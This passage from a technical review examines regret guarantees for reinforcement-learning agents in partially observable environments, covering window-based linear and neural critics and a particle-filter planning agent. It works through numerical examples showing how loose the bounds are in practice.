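Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, replace the table with a linear function, which estimates a window's value as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. They train it by ordinary temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. As with Q-learning, the usual convergence proof does not apply to windows, so they rely on filter stability. If two histories with the same last ℓ steps lead to nearly the same belief, the environment behaves almost like an MDP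 whose states are windows, and their proof accounts for the small difference.

Over N steps of training, the total shortfall from the best policy (the regret) is at most

N(e₁ + e₂) + a term of order N^(3/4) log N

where e₁ is the error from the linear features and e₂ is the error from forgetting old history. The last term matters less and less as N grows, and e₂ shrinks exponentially with the window's length. But no amount of experience reduces e₁. Somebody has to find features that can express the values of all the policies the agent tries, which is the work that end-to-end training is supposed to make unnecessary.

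Their form of filter stability is also strict, because every update, whatever the action and observation, must shrink the distance between any two beliefs to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. (Here ρ measures forgetting, not decodability.) The condition fails for the 85% sensor if the latent state switches with probability 0.1 before each reading. Two beliefs that assign A probabilities of 0 and 0.05 move to about 0.39 and 0.48 after an "A" reading, so the gap nearly doubles. By direct calculation, the condition holds only if the state switches with probability at least about 0.19. Anjarlekar and colleagues suggest that their results could extend to environments where beliefs converge only over several steps.

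### A neural critic trained on real steps

Huang and colleagues use a weaker condition of this kind and replace the linear function with a neural network. They assume that any two histories with the same last ℓ steps lead to beliefs that differ by at most (1 − ρ)^ℓ, measured by half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The difference may grow during those steps, as long as it is within this bound at the end.

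Their first step bounds the loss from replacing the history with a window. An agent that computes its belief from the window alone misjudges its next reward by at most 2r(1 − ρ)^ℓ. It also misjudges the probabilities of what happens next. No future is worth more than r/(1 − γ), so this second mistake costs at most 2γr(1 − ρ)^ℓ/(1 − γ). The two add up to 2r(1 − ρ)^ℓ/(1 − γ) at each step. Summing over all later steps, with discounting, multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most

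2r(1 − ρ)^ℓ/(1 − γ)²

The second step trains the critic, a multi-layer network that estimates future reward from a window and an action. While the policy stays fixed, the critic learns from one continuous stream of real steps and does not need independent samples. Neighbouring steps are correlated, but the stream resets with probability 1 − γ at every step, or once per 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. These resets allow Huang and colleagues to prove how quickly the correlations fade, which earlier analyses often had to assume.

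In the third step, the algorithm updates the policy separately for every window, raising the probabilities of actions with high estimated values. A new critic then starts from random weights and learns to evaluate the new policy. Over N steps in total, the algorithm goes through N^(1/3) policies and spends N^(2/3) steps on each. The regret grows no faster than N^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. This growth is sublinear, meaning slower than N, so the average shortfall goes to zero, but halving the guaranteed average takes 64 times as much experience.

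The assumptions behind this result are:

- finite sets of latent states, observations and actions, and a bounded reward
- filter stability
- coverage, meaning that the policies tried during training reach the windows and actions that the best policy would reach often enough
- a very wide network that stays near its starting weights, with a good approximation of the values close enough to reach
- a window that grows with the logarithm of N

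The network has no hidden state, so the proof applies to frame stacking but not recurrence. The proof also leaves out the policy network. Its update rule depends on the sum of all earlier critics' estimates, so the agent must store those critics or keep a table of windows. PPO instead adjusts a single policy network by gradient steps, which adds errors that the proof does not cover.

Huang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on CheeseMaze, a maze with 11 latent states and seven observations, using settings far from those in the theorem.

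| | What the proof requires for N = 100,000 | What the experiment used |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | at least 10 billion | 64 |
| Number of policies | about 46 | 200 |
| Critic steps for each policy | about 2,150 | 500 |

With a window of one step, the new algorithm and two standard baselines all did badly. Two steps worked almost as well as four, and with these longer windows the new algorithm was more stable than Q-learning and learned faster than an actor-critic baseline. The experiment shows that the method works with a network of ordinary size on an easy task. It gives little support to the theory, which explains success by assuming a network far wider than the one tested.

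### More windows than an agent could ever see

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.3, the maximum possible value is r/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of 1 is 1% of it. The window bound is then 20,000 × 0.7^ℓ, which first falls below 1 at ℓ = 28 steps. The corresponding bound by Anjarlekar and colleagues is tighter for short windows but also requires 28 steps here.

With two actions and two observations, each step in the window has four possible forms, so there are 4²⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible windows. An agent with a billion steps of experience would encounter at most one in 70 million of them. It cannot learn a separate value for each, so its network must generalise, giving sensible values to windows it was not trained on.

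The number of windows does not appear in Huang and colleagues' critic bound, but the bound does contain R, the distance that the weights may move from their starting values, and R must be large enough to reach a good approximation. For a given accuracy, the number of critic steps that the guarantee requires grows like R⁴, so a tenfold increase in R requires 10,000 times as many steps. To get the N^(5/6) rate, Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed R is enough. In effect, they assume that values vary from window to window in a pattern that such a network can easily fit. Cayci and Eryilmaz make a similar assumption about histories. Why values in real tasks should have such a pattern remains unexplained.

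The bound also requires an impractically wide network. If the input has a separate 0-or-1 entry for every possible action and observation at each of the 28 steps, plus the current action, it contains 114 numbers. Ignoring constants, the bound then requires more than 10²⁸ units per layer to reduce the critic's average squared error to 0.1.

Generalisation is probably easier than this, because many different windows lead to nearly the same belief, and a linear belief filter can replace a long window with a few running totals. A proof that used this structure might need only a small network, but neither neural proof uses it.

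Coverage also becomes harder as the window grows, even in a very easy task where the same one of two actions is always best. The best policy fills every window with that action. The starting policy chooses at random, so it has only a 1 in 2²⁹ chance of filling a 28-step window with that action and then choosing it again. Huang and colleagues' coverage number is then at least 400 million, and its square root, about 20,000, multiplies the critic's error in the regret bound.

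The proof treats this number as a constant, but in the example it grows exponentially with the window, and the window has to grow with log N. When ρ = 0.3, the number grows faster than the critic improves, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall disappears. The algorithm would probably still do well here, because coverage improves as soon as the policy begins to favour the better action. A sharper proof could use this improvement.

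### Agents built to be analysed

Another response is to design an agent around parts that theorists already understand. In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, Tan and Xu (2026) return to the model-based approach with PF-MCTQ, an algorithm that combines learning, inference and planning.

The agent fits a model of the environment to all its data by maximum likelihood, and updates it each time the data doubles. It represents its belief with J particles, each a guess at the latent state. After an action, the model moves every particle to a possible next state. The agent then weights the particles by how well they explain the new observation and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. This approximates the Bayes update without summing over every latent state.

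To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures for d steps. At the end of each simulation it uses a shortcut called QMDP, which values actions as if the latent state were about to become visible. This greatly reduces the computation needed for planning but, like distillation, gives the agent no reason to sacrifice reward for information. Suppose the agent in the two-state example could also wait without penalty. A planner that used only the shortcut would wait forever, because a reading carries a penalty of 1 and the planner expects to learn the state anyway. With two steps of lookahead, it can work out that two matching readings would make committing worthwhile.

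Tan and Xu prove a regret bound with a separate term for each approximation. They also measure the errors on a version of the tiger problem that meets all their assumptions, with γ = 0.8 and a tiger that sometimes moves.

| Source of error | What reduces it | Guaranteed rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect model | experience (N steps) | total grows like N^0.75 | N^0.57 |
| Too few particles | J particles | J^−0.027 | J^−0.59 |
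| Too few simulations | n simulations per action | n^−0.5 | n^−0.50 |
| Assuming the state will become visible | lookahead of d steps | 0.8 per extra step | 0.80 |

The guaranteed rate for particles comes from applying the general formula to this problem's 85% sensor. At that rate, halving the particle error could take about 170 billion times as many particles, whereas the measured rate implies that about three times as many are enough. The other guarantees are much closer to the measured results. Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, this one does not guarantee that the average shortfall vanishes with experience alone, because the last three errors shrink only with more computation at each step. But an engineer can see which part of the agent causes a loss and what would reduce it. With 64 particles, 64 simulations and nine steps of lookahead, each of the separately measured errors fell below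 0.05.

The assumptions again exclude many of the tasks where memory matters most. Every action must have some minimum chance of moving the environment to a state drawn from a common distribution, whatever the current state is. Every observation must also be possible in every latent state. Under the first condition, the agent eventually reaches the different parts of its environment without planning to, so occasional random actions explore enough. This condition rules out the combination lock, where a wrong action spoils the rest of the episode, and the T-maze, where the signal's meaning never changes. The constants can still be exponentially large in hard problems, so the result does not contradict the lower bounds.

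Tan and Xu show that an agent can stop exploring if it starts with enough recorded episodes that cover what the best policy would do. Its total shortfall from learning then grows only like √N.

For larger tasks, Tan and Xu built a deep version with a neural model, a policy network and a critic. It uses no belief lookahead (d = 0), because the search tree would be too large with continuous actions and observations. They tested it on four simulated robots with either positions or velocities hidden. They state that these tasks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments are evidence that the design is practical, but not that the guarantee applies to it.

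The comparison with recurrent agents covers only the early part of training. On the four-legged robot, the particle agent learned a good policy within the first few thousand steps, but the original version's policy collapsed in a longer run of about 49,000 steps. The main fix was to update the policy only once every ten steps. Towards the end of training, the corrected version averaged 893 ± 177 with positions hidden and 822 ± 268 with velocities hidden (three runs each, 95% margins), compared with −396 and −518 for the original.

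On the hopping and walking robots, the particle agent did about as well as a recurrent agent trained with SAC and, early in training, usually better than a GRU agent trained with PPO. On a simulated cheetah, it did well when it couldn't observe velocities but struggled when it couldn't observe positions, perhaps because errors in the learned model mattered more there. On the four-legged robot, it took about 30% of the recurrent SAC agent's computing time per step, after a warm start of 86 seconds, though the GRU agent was even faster. Tan and Xu do not claim that their agent would stay ahead with more training. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks often help on this kind of robot task for reasons other than memory, so these tasks are a weak test of whether an explicit belief is better than a learned one.
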